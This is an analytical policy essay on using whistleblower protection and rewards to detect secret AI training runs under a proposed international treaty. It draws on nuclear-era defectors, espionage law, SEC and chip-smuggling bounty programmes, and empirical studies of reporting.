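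Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona. He secretly took about 60 photographs there and gave them to the *Sunday Times*, which reported in October 1986 that Israel had an underground plutonium plant and probably enough material for 100 to 200 nuclear weapons. Most outside estimates had been much lower. Before the article appeared, an Israeli agent persuaded Vanunu to travel from London to Rome, where other agents drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country and renewed the ban year after year.

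Vanunu's photographs changed what the world knew about Israel's nuclear program, but Israel kept its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had not exposed a breach of it. The United States, Israel's main ally, did not press the matter.

Of the three, Pasechnik achieved the most, largely because he brought detailed information to a government that could protect him and act on it. He is also the only one whose report would clearly have met the terms of Article X, because he gave it to a state party to the treaty his country was breaking. Mirzayanov and Vanunu went to newspapers. Article X would therefore favour the route that worked best, although three famous cases are a small sample, and insiders who failed or whom governments silenced early may have left no public record.

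### Citizens as treaty inspectors

Researchers had proposed organising such reports long before these cases. Around 1960 the American arms-control researcher Lewis Bohn argued that inspectors should examine what people knew as well as what they had built. Inspectors could question scientists and officials, and governments would tell their citizens to report violations. In the 1990s the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime atomic bomb project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, developed the idea as "societal verification". Under his plan, a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would require every state to pass a law giving its citizens the right and duty to report violations to an international authority. Rotblat also campaigned for Vanunu's release.

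The case for citizens' reporting rests on numbers. If n people know about a secret project and each has an independent probability q of reporting it, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person on a secret project has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20. The head of the project would therefore have to keep the staff very small, which is difficult for a large training run.

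The Soviet biological weapons programme is a strong counterexample. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people from the 1970s, yet no senior scientist defected until Pasechnik in 1989. Many staff did not know the real purpose of their work. The state selected and watched those who did, so their choices were hardly independent, and they had no safe way to contact anyone abroad. Article X addresses the lack of safe contact, but no treaty can stop a government from choosing loyal staff and keeping most of them ignorant.

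The MIRI draft includes a version of Bohn's interviews. Article IX allows the United States and China to interview researchers who have done restricted work or now work in related fields. An interview could give a frightened researcher a chance to speak without seeking out the inspectors. But the draft lets the researcher's home state oversee the interview, and few people would expose a secret government project with an official listening. Interviewers should spend some time alone with every researcher, so that the government cannot tell who has reported something.

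Article X gives people a right to report, while Rotblat wanted a duty as well. A duty would help an engineer explain a report to angry colleagues, because staying silent would have been illegal. However, it would also criminalise people who kept quiet out of fear, and a repressive government could use it to make citizens inform on one another. A right with strong protection is therefore safer. A legislature could still impose a duty on a few people with special responsibility, such as a data centre's compliance officer.

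### Secrecy and espionage law

An engineer who reports a secret government project will usually have to reveal classified information. Under the US Espionage Act, anyone who wilfully gives national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison. Giving it to a foreign government, with reason to believe that this will harm the United States or help the other country, carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment or, in some cases, death. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body would have to share an American engineer's report with China, so a prosecutor might try to charge the engineer with the more serious offence. Chinese law makes it a crime to give state secrets to any institution, organisation or person outside the country, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment or, in the most serious cases, death. Russia widened its definition of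 treason in 2012 to include helping international organisations act against its security.

Existing whistleblower laws mostly avoid conflict with secrecy law by giving it priority. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects only a "lawful act", which would exclude an unauthorised leak of classified information. The EU Directive does not affect national rules on classified information. American intelligence staff can take some classified complaints to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees of Congress, but not to an international body.

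A general ban on retaliation, such as the one in Article X, would probably not change this, because courts are reluctant to conclude that a legislature has repealed part of an espionage statute without saying so. Each Party would need to amend its secrecy law so that reporting a listed violation to the Technical Body through the official channel is not a crime.

Courts have sometimes considered whether a whistleblower had an official channel. David Shayler, a former officer of the British security service MI5, gave secret documents to a newspaper. In 2002 the House of Lords ruled that he could not argue in his defence that publication was in the public interest, partly because he could have taken his concerns to various officials. If Parliament added the Technical Body to the authorised recipients, that reasoning would help a whistleblower who used the official channel. The European Court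 of Human Rights has gone further in protecting whistleblowers. Constantin Bucur, who worked for Romania's intelligence service, revealed in 1996 that it was illegally tapping the telephones of journalists and politicians, and a military court gave him a suspended prison sentence. In 2013 the European court held that his conviction violated his freedom of expression.

At least one treaty already protects reports to an international body in broad terms. The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, in force since 2006, forbids officials to punish anyone for giving information, "whether true or false", to the UN experts who inspect prisons. So states can accept such a rule even about their own prisons and police. But neither the United States nor China has joined the protocol, and both would probably care more about their secret AI projects than about their prisons.

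The best argument for an exception is that a Party has no legitimate secret to protect in a chip cluster that it has promised to declare. A whistleblower would only need to reveal where the cluster is, roughly how many chips it holds and whether it is training a model. The exception could cover those facts but not the model itself, its military purpose or the names of other staff. A government would still worry that an employee might mistakenly report a classified data centre that it had properly declared. The Technical Body could check the location against its register and destroy the report if the site was already listed. Such a mistake would do little harm if it revealed only an address that the Technical Body already had.

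An exception of this kind could preserve a right to report in countries whose courts will rule against the government. The right would offer much less protection where the courts answer to the government running the secret project. Whistleblowers there would have to leave the country before anyone identified them, as Pasechnik did, and a Party would have to be ready to take them in. Article X extends its offer of asylum to their families, but a government could refuse passports to the families of scientists it suspected.

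## How whistleblower rewards are paid and set

Legal protection reduces what an engineer loses by reporting an illegal training run, but the engineer still gains nothing by reporting it. Someone who feels no strong duty to report will usually stay silent rather than risk their job. A whistleblower reward, which a government pays for information that leads to a successful enforcement action, can give that person a reason to report. American law offers informants a share of a penalty, a share of the money recovered in a private lawsuit, or a fixed bounty.

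### A tip to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, runs a reward programme that Congress created in 2010. Suppose a sales manager at a listed company discovers that it has been reporting sales that never took place. To earn an award, the manager must give the SEC original information before investigators ask for it. The information must come from the manager's own knowledge or analysis. It does not count if the SEC already has it from someone else, or if it only repeats news reports or court documents.

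The manager can stay anonymous by using a lawyer. The manager signs the form under penalty of perjury, and the lawyer checks the manager's identity, keeps the signed form and submits the tip. The SEC can investigate without knowing the manager's name, but it must learn the name before it pays an award.

SEC staff then decide whether to pursue the tip, and an investigation can take years. The tip qualifies for an award only if it caused them to open an investigation or extend one to new conduct, or if it contributed significantly to the result. Suppose the SEC orders the company to pay $50 million and collects $40 million. Because the order exceeds $1 million, the manager has 90 days to claim an award after the SEC publishes a notice of the case. The award must be 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, which is $4 million to $12 million. The SEC pays more for important information and continuing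 help, and less to someone who delayed unreasonably or took part in the fraud. Anyone convicted of a crime connected with the case gets nothing.

The manager can contest the staff's preliminary decision, and the commissioners then make the final one. If they refuse an award, the manager has 30 days to appeal to a federal court. A manager who wanted 30 per cent but receives 10 cannot appeal, because the law leaves the percentage to the SEC. The SEC pays awards from a fund that it fills with penalties, so the defrauded investors do not pay for them.

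### Private lawsuits and fixed bounties

The manager in this example depends on officials who are willing to act. By contrast, the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union army, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files the complaint in secret, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days, and often takes years, to decide whether to take over the case. If it takes over and wins, the whistleblower usually receives 15 to 25 per cent of the proceeds. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone for 25 to 30 per cent. These shares can be very large because a losing defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim.

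The Act covers only false claims that cost the government money, and an illegal training run normally costs it nothing. Congress could create a similar right to sue over treaty violations, which might help when the government would rather not know what a favoured AI firm is doing. But the government could still protect the firm, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that the Justice Department can take over a whistleblower's suit and have it dismissed against the whistleblower's wishes. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that private suits under the Act are unconstitutional, although several appeals courts had earlier upheld them.

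A government can pay a fixed bounty without a lawsuit or a penalty. The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme, started in 1984, advertises a maximum sum, often $5 million or $10 million, for information about a particular target. It first covered terrorism and now also covers hacking by foreign governments and the financing of North Korea's weapons. In 2003 the department paid $30 million to the person who revealed where Saddam Hussein's two sons were hiding. The money comes from the department's budget. The Secretary of State decides who receives it, and no court can review that decision.

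An older American law comes closer to what an AI treaty would need. Since 1955 the government has been able to pay up to $500,000 for information that leads it to an atomic weapon or nuclear material illegally brought into or made in the country. A foreign informant and their immediate family can also receive visas. The government can pay once it finds the weapon, without waiting for a trial.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

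A bill from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner would have BIS, the office that enforces export controls, pay for tips about smuggled chips. The senators modelled it on the SEC's whistleblower programme, according to the Office of Senator Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026.

Under the passed text of the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, anyone can qualify for a reward, including foreigners, except federal employees doing their jobs and people on any of three government blacklists. Its definition of original information closely follows the SEC's. Informants can report through a secure website, or anonymously with or without a lawyer, but the Secretary of Commerce can require a name before paying. They must also provide the information under penalty of perjury.

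The award would be 10 to 30 per cent of the fine the government collects. The bill sets no minimum fine, but it makes awards discretionary (the Secretary "may" pay) and does not mention an appeal. The money would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which would hold the fines from cases that began with or depended on a whistleblower. After paying awards and running costs, BIS could spend the rest on enforcement. Any money left at the end of the year would go to the Treasury, except an amount reserved for outstanding awards.

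The drafters also copied the SEC's exclusions for people whose job is to find violations, such as compliance staff and internal auditors. These people can earn an award only in special cases, such as when they reported the problem inside the company at least 120 days earlier or reasonably believed that a report was necessary to prevent "significant financial harm". The second exception makes sense for securities fraud but hardly fits chip smuggling, where the harm is to national security. An auditor who noticed fake servers might therefore have to wait four months to qualify for an award, during which the real servers could already be in use in China.

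Informants' awards would vary widely under the bill. If a tip had led to the $300 million fine that BIS imposed on Seagate, the award would have been between $30 million and $90 million. The person who told investigators about the pallets of chips in New Jersey might have received almost nothing, even though the government seized more than $50 million in that operation. The bill lists forfeited property among the results it is supposed to reward, but it bases awards only on fines. A 30 per cent share of the maximum criminal fine for one violation is only $300,000. BIS could impose a much larger civil fine, but a smuggler's shell company would probably have no money left to pay it.

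Representative Thomas Kean's latest text of the House version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), requires the Secretary to pay an award when the fine exceeds $1 million. The maximum criminal fine for one violation is exactly $1 million, so that fine alone would not trigger the requirement. The fund would keep at least $100 million instead of returning nearly everything to the Treasury each year, making it easier to pay awards in cases where the government collected little. Neither text excludes people who took part in the smuggling, so the House version might require the Secretary to pay a ringleader who reported the scheme first.

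The House version also protects employees who have reported only to their employer. The Senate's bill appears to protect them too, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Secretary. The Supreme Court interpreted a similar definition in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). It ruled unanimously that the SEC programme's ban on retaliation did not protect Paul Somers, because he had complained to senior managers about suspected securities violations but had not told the SEC before the company dismissed him. An employee who warned a chip dealer's management and was dismissed before contacting BIS could lose a case under the Senate's bill for the same reason.

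The bill has not become law. The House held the Senate's version at the desk instead of sending it to a committee (wtfvote.us, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved Kean's bill by 43 votes to 1 in April (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). It also unanimously approved a separate bill to raise civil penalties for export violations, which would make the awards larger. In June Kean submitted the reward programme as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

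Congressional leaders have since concentrated on other chip bills. In July the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed three that might be added to the Senate's defence bill, and the reward programme was not among them. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported on 4 December that leaders had agreed to attach the same three to the final defence bill. One of them would require companies to track the location or inventory of chips sent abroad. The reward programme will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress adds it to the defence bill or the House passes it separately.

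### When an insider gains by reporting

An insider who weighs the consequences will report if

a × R + m > C

where a is the chance of receiving an award, R is its size, m is the value the insider puts on doing the right thing, and C is the expected cost of reporting. The cost includes lost pay, legal fees and the loss of friends at work.

Suppose the engineer who schedules jobs at Larkfield AI earns $500,000 a year, expects reporting to cost four years' pay, or $2 million, and values a clear conscience at $200,000. If the chance of an award is 0.2, the award must exceed $9 million for the engineer to expect to gain from reporting. At the maximum rate of 30 per cent, the government would have to collect more than $30 million from Larkfield. At the minimum rate of 10 per cent, it would have to collect more than $90 million.

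Governments can also make reporting worthwhile without raising the award. If legal protection reduced the expected cost of reporting to $500,000, an award of just over $1.5 million would be enough. If the chance of an award doubled to 0.4, with the cost still at $2 million, the necessary award would fall to $4.5 million. A law that guarantees payment might therefore encourage more reporting than one that offers a larger sum at the Secretary's discretion. Faster payment would also help, because most people value money less if they have to wait five years for it.

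The reward must also stay below the sanction, because otherwise the whistleblower and the violator could profit by colluding, as the legal scholar Yehonatan Givati pointed out in 2016. Suppose a government offered $10 million for reporting an undeclared chip cluster, and the only penalties were a $1 million fine and the loss of the chips. Two friends could buy 17 H100s for about $530,000, hide them and have one report the other, making almost $8.5 million. Setting the reward at 30 per cent of the fine rules this out, because the pair would always pay more than they received. With a fixed bounty, the threat of prison would still put most people off playing the violator.

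Larkfield could also pay the engineer to stay silent. If it expected a fine of $790 million, the engineer's award would be at most $237 million, so any payment between those sums would leave both better off. But Larkfield could not enforce the deal in court, and the engineer could take the money and report anyway. Larkfield would also have to make a similar offer to everyone else who knew.

### Fifty insiders at Larkfield

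Larkfield expects to gain $500 million from its run. When the probability of punishment was 0.2, the fine needed to deter it was $2.5 billion, far more than the firm's value of $1 billion. Now suppose a reward programme gives each of 50 insiders an independent probability of 0.02 of reporting. The probability that at least one reports is

1 − (0.98)^50 ≈ 0.636

or about 64 per cent. If every report leads to punishment, the necessary fine (the gain divided by the probability) falls to about $790 million. Larkfield could pay that, so the threat becomes credible. If the authorities also had a separate 0.2 chance of discovering the run by other means, the total probability would be about 71 per cent and the fine about $705 million.

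The result depends heavily on how often reports lead to fines. If only half did, the probability of punishment would be about 32 per cent, and the necessary fine would be almost $1.6 billion, which Larkfield could not pay. The firm could also respond by telling fewer people. With 20 insiders instead of 50, the chance of a report would fall to 33 per cent.

The most doubtful assumption is that employees decide independently whether to report. Larkfield's employees work for the same managers, hear the same legal advice and may own shares that would lose value if anyone reported. The firm can hire people who share its outlook. If it dismisses one person who complains, the others see it. Some employees may also assume that a colleague will report instead.

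Suppose instead that there is an 80 per cent chance that Larkfield's staff are loyal and nobody will report, and a 20 per cent chance that they are unhappy and each has a 0.1 probability of reporting. Each employee's overall probability of reporting is still 0.02, but the chance of at least one report is now only about 20 per cent, because extra insiders hardly help when the whole group is loyal. The necessary fine returns to about $2.5 billion, so having 50 potential informants no longer reduces it.

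Rewards may be more useful than this suggests if they appeal to an employee who thinks differently from the rest, such as one who has large debts or is about to leave. Suppliers and cleaners, who might not share the staff's loyalties, might also report for money. A programme should therefore be open to outsiders, as the SEC's programme and the one in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act are.

### When there is no fine to share

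Percentage rewards work well in securities cases because the offenders are often rich companies and the penalties are large. Few AI laws have comparable penalties. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so a 30 per cent share would be $300,000. With a 0.2 chance of success, the engineer would value that at $60,000, far too little to cover a $2 million loss. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines for big companies, but Larkfield has hardly any revenue, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, and a 30 per cent share of that would be €4.5 million.

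Prison sentences don't raise any money for rewards at all. If a court imprisoned Larkfield's managers and the firm went bankrupt, the deterrent effect might be excellent, but there would be no money for a reward. A law could include forfeited property in the calculation, and 30 per cent of Larkfield's $16 million worth of chips would be $4.8 million. That would help in many smuggling cases, but the engineer would still receive less than the $9 million needed.

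Percentage rewards can also encourage people to report too late. A tip on the fifth day of Larkfield's run could stop it before it crossed the Strict Threshold, but waiting until the 73rd day would expose a more serious offence and could earn the whistleblower a larger share. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act makes timeliness one of four factors in setting an award, but it gives the government 60 days to decide whether a report is credible. If officials took that long, the model would probably be finished before they confirmed the report.

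A fixed bounty solves these problems by paying for the discovery. The law could offer the most for information that stops a run before it crosses the threshold, and less for evidence of a completed run. For hidden clusters, a bounty of $10,000 per chip would come to $170,000 for 17 H100s and $10 million for 1,000. If the government also confiscated the chips, nobody could profit by buying a cluster and reporting it, because each chip would cost about three times as much as the bounty for it. The law would need a different rule for offenders who rented chips, since they would not lose any chips of their own.

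A national government could use its ordinary budget to reward reports about private firms. Ten awards a year of $10 million each would cost $100 million, less than half of BIS's 2026 budget. An annual fee of $10 on each of ten million registered chips would raise the same amount from the industry instead.

A government that is breaking the treaty will not pay for evidence against itself, and it would not pay a fine under the MIRI draft either. An international fund could pay the rewards instead if Parties contributed before anyone knew who would violate the agreement. The Technical Body could then decide on awards without asking the Executive Council, where the United States and China could each veto a payment to one of their own citizens. The United States' War Crimes Rewards Program already offers up to $5 million for information that helps arrest certain people charged by international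 courts.

### Paying people to report on their own state

Scher and colleagues are cautious about paying people to report on their own country. If the United States helped to pay a Chinese engineer for information about a secret laboratory in China, the Chinese government could call it espionage. The accusation would be hard to answer, since intelligence services recruit agents in much the same way. China already pays its own citizens to report foreign spies, and an engineer who took money from a treaty fund could be reported too. In 2017 the Beijing authorities offered up to 500,000 yuan, then about $72,000, for such reports.

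American programmes take different approaches to paying foreign officials for information. The SEC refuses awards to people who obtained the information while working for a foreign government. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act has no such exclusion, so it would allow the United States to pay a Chinese official who revealed how a state laboratory bought smuggled chips. Rewards for Justice openly seeks information from people who work for hostile governments.

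False reports are another reason for caution. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American officials used the story to argue for the 2003 invasion. In 2011 he admitted that he had invented it because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein's government. He lied without any promise of a bounty, but a bounty would give more people a reason to try. Under the MIRI draft, a believable lie could contribute to sanctions or even a military attack.

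The usual safeguard is to pay only after inspectors have confirmed the report. A report of an undeclared chip cluster is easier to check than a claim about someone's plans, because the cluster is in a particular place that inspectors can visit. But if the accused government blocks the inspection, a truthful informant might never be paid.

Supporters of payment can reply that a treaty changes what loyalty requires. A state that has promised not to train large models in secret should not object when an employee holds it to that promise. These insiders also stand to lose far more by reporting than the Larkfield engineer does. It seems unfair to ask people to risk Vanunu's fate for everyone's benefit and then leave them without an income. Governments have long paid defectors secretly, and a fund with published rules might be less open to abuse than payments by an intelligence service.

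Money would probably still not persuade many people in secret state projects to inform. If an engineer faced a 50 per cent chance of a prison sentence that felt as bad as losing $40 million, the expected loss would be $20 million. With a 20 per cent chance of payment, the reward would have to be about $100 million to offset that loss. An informant who received that much would appear to have acted for the money, and so large a reward would attract fabricated reports.

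The best compromise is to pay bounties for reports of violations by private firms and compensation for reports about states. National authorities would pay the bounties to people who reported firms in their own countries. For a report about a state, an international fund would cover relocation, legal costs and a fixed number of years' lost income, but would not add a prize. Four years' pay for the Larkfield engineer would come to $2 million. The fund could pay modest living expenses while investigators checked the report, and the rest once they had independent evidence. If the government refused an inspection, that evidence could include satellite images or power records. This arrangement would help people who already wanted to report but could not afford to leave, and would attract few who cared only about money.

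## Evidence on whether rewards and protection produce reports

The estimate that 50 insiders at Larkfield AI would give a 64 per cent chance of a report was based on an invented 2 per cent chance that any one of them would come forward. Nobody has measured that chance for AI. The nearest evidence comes from other industries and mostly concerns fraud.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined what makes people report wrongdoing and what stops them. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work and filling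 in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the report.

They left a field blank when the sources did not settle it, so many of their results are ranges. The lower figure is the result if every unclear case is a no, and the higher figure is the result if every unclear case is a yes.

| Feature of the case | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower worked for the organisation | 90–93% |
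| Motive at least partly moral | at least 87% |
| Grudge among the motives | at least 33% |
| Money among the motives | 27% |
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Fear of retaliation was a deterrent | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 40–83% |
| Fear of losing social standing was a deterrent | 47–77% |

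The figure for money is easy to misread because most of the 30 had no reward to hope for. Only four used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Some of the eight people with a financial motive expected to gain from their own employer, as an auditor might for finding a problem. Money may have been the only motive for one person, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme.

Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported outside it. Four received death threats, and three of those worked for private companies.

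The sample contains only people who reported successfully and became well known for it, a serious weakness that Beri and Baker acknowledge. If 87 per cent of the colleagues who kept quiet also thought the conduct was wrong, moral conviction would not predict who reports. Beri and Baker noted what they could find about silent colleagues and used it when judging motives, but they had too little information to publish a comparison group. The focus on well-known cases probably also explains why so few of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, since informants who stay anonymous seldom become well known. About three-quarters of the cases are American. The sample is also small. Even if the 30 whistleblowers had been drawn at random from all whistleblowers, finding eight with a financial motive would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 12 to 46 per cent.

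Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. The office should pay informants a large share of the sanction, perhaps more than the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent, and sanctions should exceed what a violator expects to gain. The law should forbid retaliation and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence. Informants should be able to report anonymously, and the office should protect their identities from hackers. It should have enough staff and money to process tips, and it should provide advisers for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. It also needs publicity and visible support from officials and industry leaders.

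The 30 cases best support the recommendations on protection, because retaliation was common and many of the people who reported did so despite fearing it. They provide much less evidence on rewards, for which Beri and Baker rely mainly on other research.

### What happens when rewards are larger

In 2010, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published the best-known study of who uncovers corporate fraud. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than any other group. The media and non-financial regulators each exposed 13 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

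Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare firms send many of their bills to the government, so their employees can often earn a reward under the False Claims Act. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because a hospital clerk who handles false invoices can probably recognise fraud more easily than a bank employee who sees one side of a complicated trade.

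*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines 5,138 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. In 1994, 2002 and 2007, appeals courts in different parts of the United States made decisions that increased what whistleblowers could expect from such a lawsuit. The 2002 decision, for example, allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint. Each decision applied only in its own region, so the paper compares the change in the affected courts with the change elsewhere over the same period.

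The affected courts received 6.9 per cent more lawsuits. Filings elsewhere did not fall, which suggests that whistleblowers were bringing new cases and not just choosing a more generous court. The Justice Department also spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average case. The share of cases it joined rose by about 3 per cent, as did the share that ended in a settlement.

This is much stronger evidence than case histories, but the effect is modest. If the same increase applied at Larkfield, each insider's chance of reporting would rise from 2 per cent to 2.14 per cent, and the chance of at least one report from 64 to 66 per cent. However, the study measured the effect of enlarging an existing reward, and introducing a new one might have a larger effect.

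Dey and colleagues also followed up to 1,168 employees who had sued, and compared them with co-workers of the same sex, similar age and similar position. The whistleblowers' incomes were lower by up to 8.6 per cent, or about $6,500 a year, even ten years later. The average expected reward was about $140,000, which would cover that loss for more than 20 years. But the study estimated each person's income from the median income of their neighbourhood, so someone who lost a job and stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. The rewards were also more uneven than the average suggests, because fewer than 30 per cent of the lawsuits led to a settlement.

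### Protection on paper and in practice

The False Claims Act has banned retaliation since 1986, but employees reported no retaliation in only 21 per cent of the cases that Dey and colleagues examined, and said they had lost their jobs in more than a third. These accounts come from people who were suing their employers, but they suggest that a ban alone does not stop retaliation. An employer may still retaliate if a lawsuit years later would cost less than keeping a troublesome employee.

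There is little direct evidence on whether stronger protection produces more reports. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. Participants played managers who could misbehave, employees who could report them and prosecutors who could investigate. Employees made more reports when protection was easy to obtain, but more of these reports were false. An employee who expected to be dismissed could make a report to keep the job. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate. Requiring some factual support for a report reduced the problem.

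Article X of the MIRI draft, which protects people who give credible information in good faith, already contains such a condition. The condition matters more for employment protection than for asylum, because few people would flee their country to avoid losing a job.

### The SEC's annual figures

The SEC's programme is the usual example of a successful reward scheme. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) put that year's awards at more than $255 million, the programme's third-highest annual total, and its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) recorded a sharp fall. The raw number of tips is misleading because two people submitted thousands of them, as Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* pointed out, so the table excludes theirs.

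| Fiscal year | All tips | Tips without those two people | People who received awards | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 18,000 | about 11,000 | 68 | about $600 million |
| 2024 | about 24,980 | about 11,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 15,000 | 48 | $60 million |

In fiscal 2026, which ended in September, the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). Annual totals vary widely because a few large awards make up much of them. One person received $279 million in 2023, almost half of that year's total.

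In 2024 the SEC made one award for about every 530 tips, or every 230 if the two prolific senders are excluded. These ratios only approximate a success rate, because most awards go to people who reported years earlier, but they show that an informant's chance of payment is small at the outset. The Larkfield calculations assumed a chance of one in five. That may be too high, even though an engineer with logs of an illegal run has far better information than the average SEC informant.

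Advocates quoted in Whistleblowers Blog's *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* warned that smaller awards would discourage reports. The figures do not show this yet. Tips from everyone except the two prolific senders rose by about a third in 2025, while awards fell by three-quarters. But people who reported that year could not have seen the annual total for awards. The law firm Orrick (2026) also noted that SEC complaints of every kind rose by nearly 19 per cent, so something other than rewards may have caused both increases.

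Awards to informants may shrink again because they are a percentage of sanctions, which have fallen. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, well below the year before. An AI reward tied to fines would likewise depend on how willing each new government was to impose them.

None of these numbers measures deterrence. A programme that deterred every company from breaking the law would receive no valid tips, while a rise in tips could mean more crime, more publicity or more willingness to report. To measure deterrence, researchers need data on the misconduct itself.

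The economist Jetson Leder-Luis found such data in the bills that hospitals and doctors send to Medicare, the American health programme for older people. He used claims from 1999 to 2016 to see how spending changed on the treatments at issue in four groups of whistleblower lawsuits, each group covering one type of fraud. whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study* reports that the government saved about ten times what it recovered in settlements. This is good evidence that whistleblowers can stop an abuse well beyond the firm they report. The four groups involved large frauds, though, so the average lawsuit probably saves much less. There is also no record of secret training runs comparable to Medicare's record of every bill.

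### False reports

Rewards might attract fabricated reports and rumours as well as truthful reports. The SEC receives many useless tips, including about 12,000 from two people in 2025. That year it permanently barred five people from the programme for repeatedly claiming awards without a reasonable basis. Dey and colleagues found that most whistleblower lawsuits do not lead to a settlement.

Nothing in the study suggests that larger rewards made the average report worse by attracting many baseless lawsuits. If they had mainly attracted such lawsuits, the share that settled should have fallen after the three court decisions, but it rose slightly. The 1994 decision could also explain this result. It let whistleblowers settle without the Justice Department's approval in cases the department had not joined, which may have made some defendants more willing to settle and the department more willing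 to join cases.

False reports weaken deterrence only if officials believe them. Let p be the chance that a firm pays the fine F if it breaks the law, and q the chance that it pays if it obeys. Breaking the law brings a gain of G, so obedience is the better choice when

(p − q) × F > G

Fining obedient firms by mistake weakens deterrence, because a firm gains less by obeying if it may be fined anyway. With p at 0.636 and no mistaken fines, a fine of $790 million would deter Larkfield from its $500 million run. If one in ten obedient firms were also fined, the fine would need to be about $930 million. If one in five were, it would need to be $1.15 billion, which is more than Larkfield is worth.

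The office therefore needs enough staff to tell good tips from bad ones. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people for this work. A treaty with a few thousand covered clusters would probably attract fewer tips than the American stock market does.

### Money and moral motives

Some critics fear that rewards turn a moral act into a transaction and so deter people who would have reported out of conscience. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim et al., 2010) reports interviews with 26 people who had brought successful cases against drug companies. Their leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism, and all of them denied that the reward had motivated the lawsuit. Half reported stress-related health problems. Many felt that the money did not match their sacrifices (Bankhead, 2010). If they described their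 motives accurately, the offer of a reward did not stop these people from acting on conscience. But the interviews cannot show whether it deterred others, because anyone put off by the offer would not have been in the sample.

In a typical whistleblowing experiment, participants play employees of an imaginary firm, see a manager profiting at others' expense, and can report it if they give up some of their own earnings. Only some participants can earn a reward for reporting. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review of these experiments by Wallmeier, who concluded that rewards make people more likely to report, but that the evidence conflicts on whether rewards displace moral motives.

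Two studies reached different results on whether rewards increase reporting. In a 2020 laboratory experiment, Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo found that rewards increased reporting and did not substantially displace people's concern for what others would think of them. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel had earlier given hypothetical cases to more than 2,000 employees and found that a reward added little, and could be counterproductive, when people considered the misconduct deeply offensive. Both methods are limited because laboratory participants risk only a few dollars and survey respondents risk nothing.

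A reward is most likely to deter reporting when it is small. Suppose an engineer expects reporting to cost $2 million but values doing the right thing at $2.1 million, and so would report without a reward. A law then offers a $300,000 award with a 0.2 chance of payment, worth $60,000 on average. If the offer reduces the moral value by a tenth, to $1.89 million, the total falls to $1.95 million and the engineer stays silent. With the same cost and chance of payment, an engineer who values doing the right thing at only $200,000 would need a $9 million award, or $10 million if the offer destroyed the moral motive completely. A legislature should therefore either pay enough to cover the cost of reporting or describe a smaller payment as compensation.

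### Waiting for a larger sanction

An insider who will receive a share of the fine may gain by letting the violation grow before reporting it. In fiscal 2025, when 48 people received awards, the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay. Delay is therefore fairly common even among successful informants, but the figure does not show whether they waited out of fear or to get a larger award.

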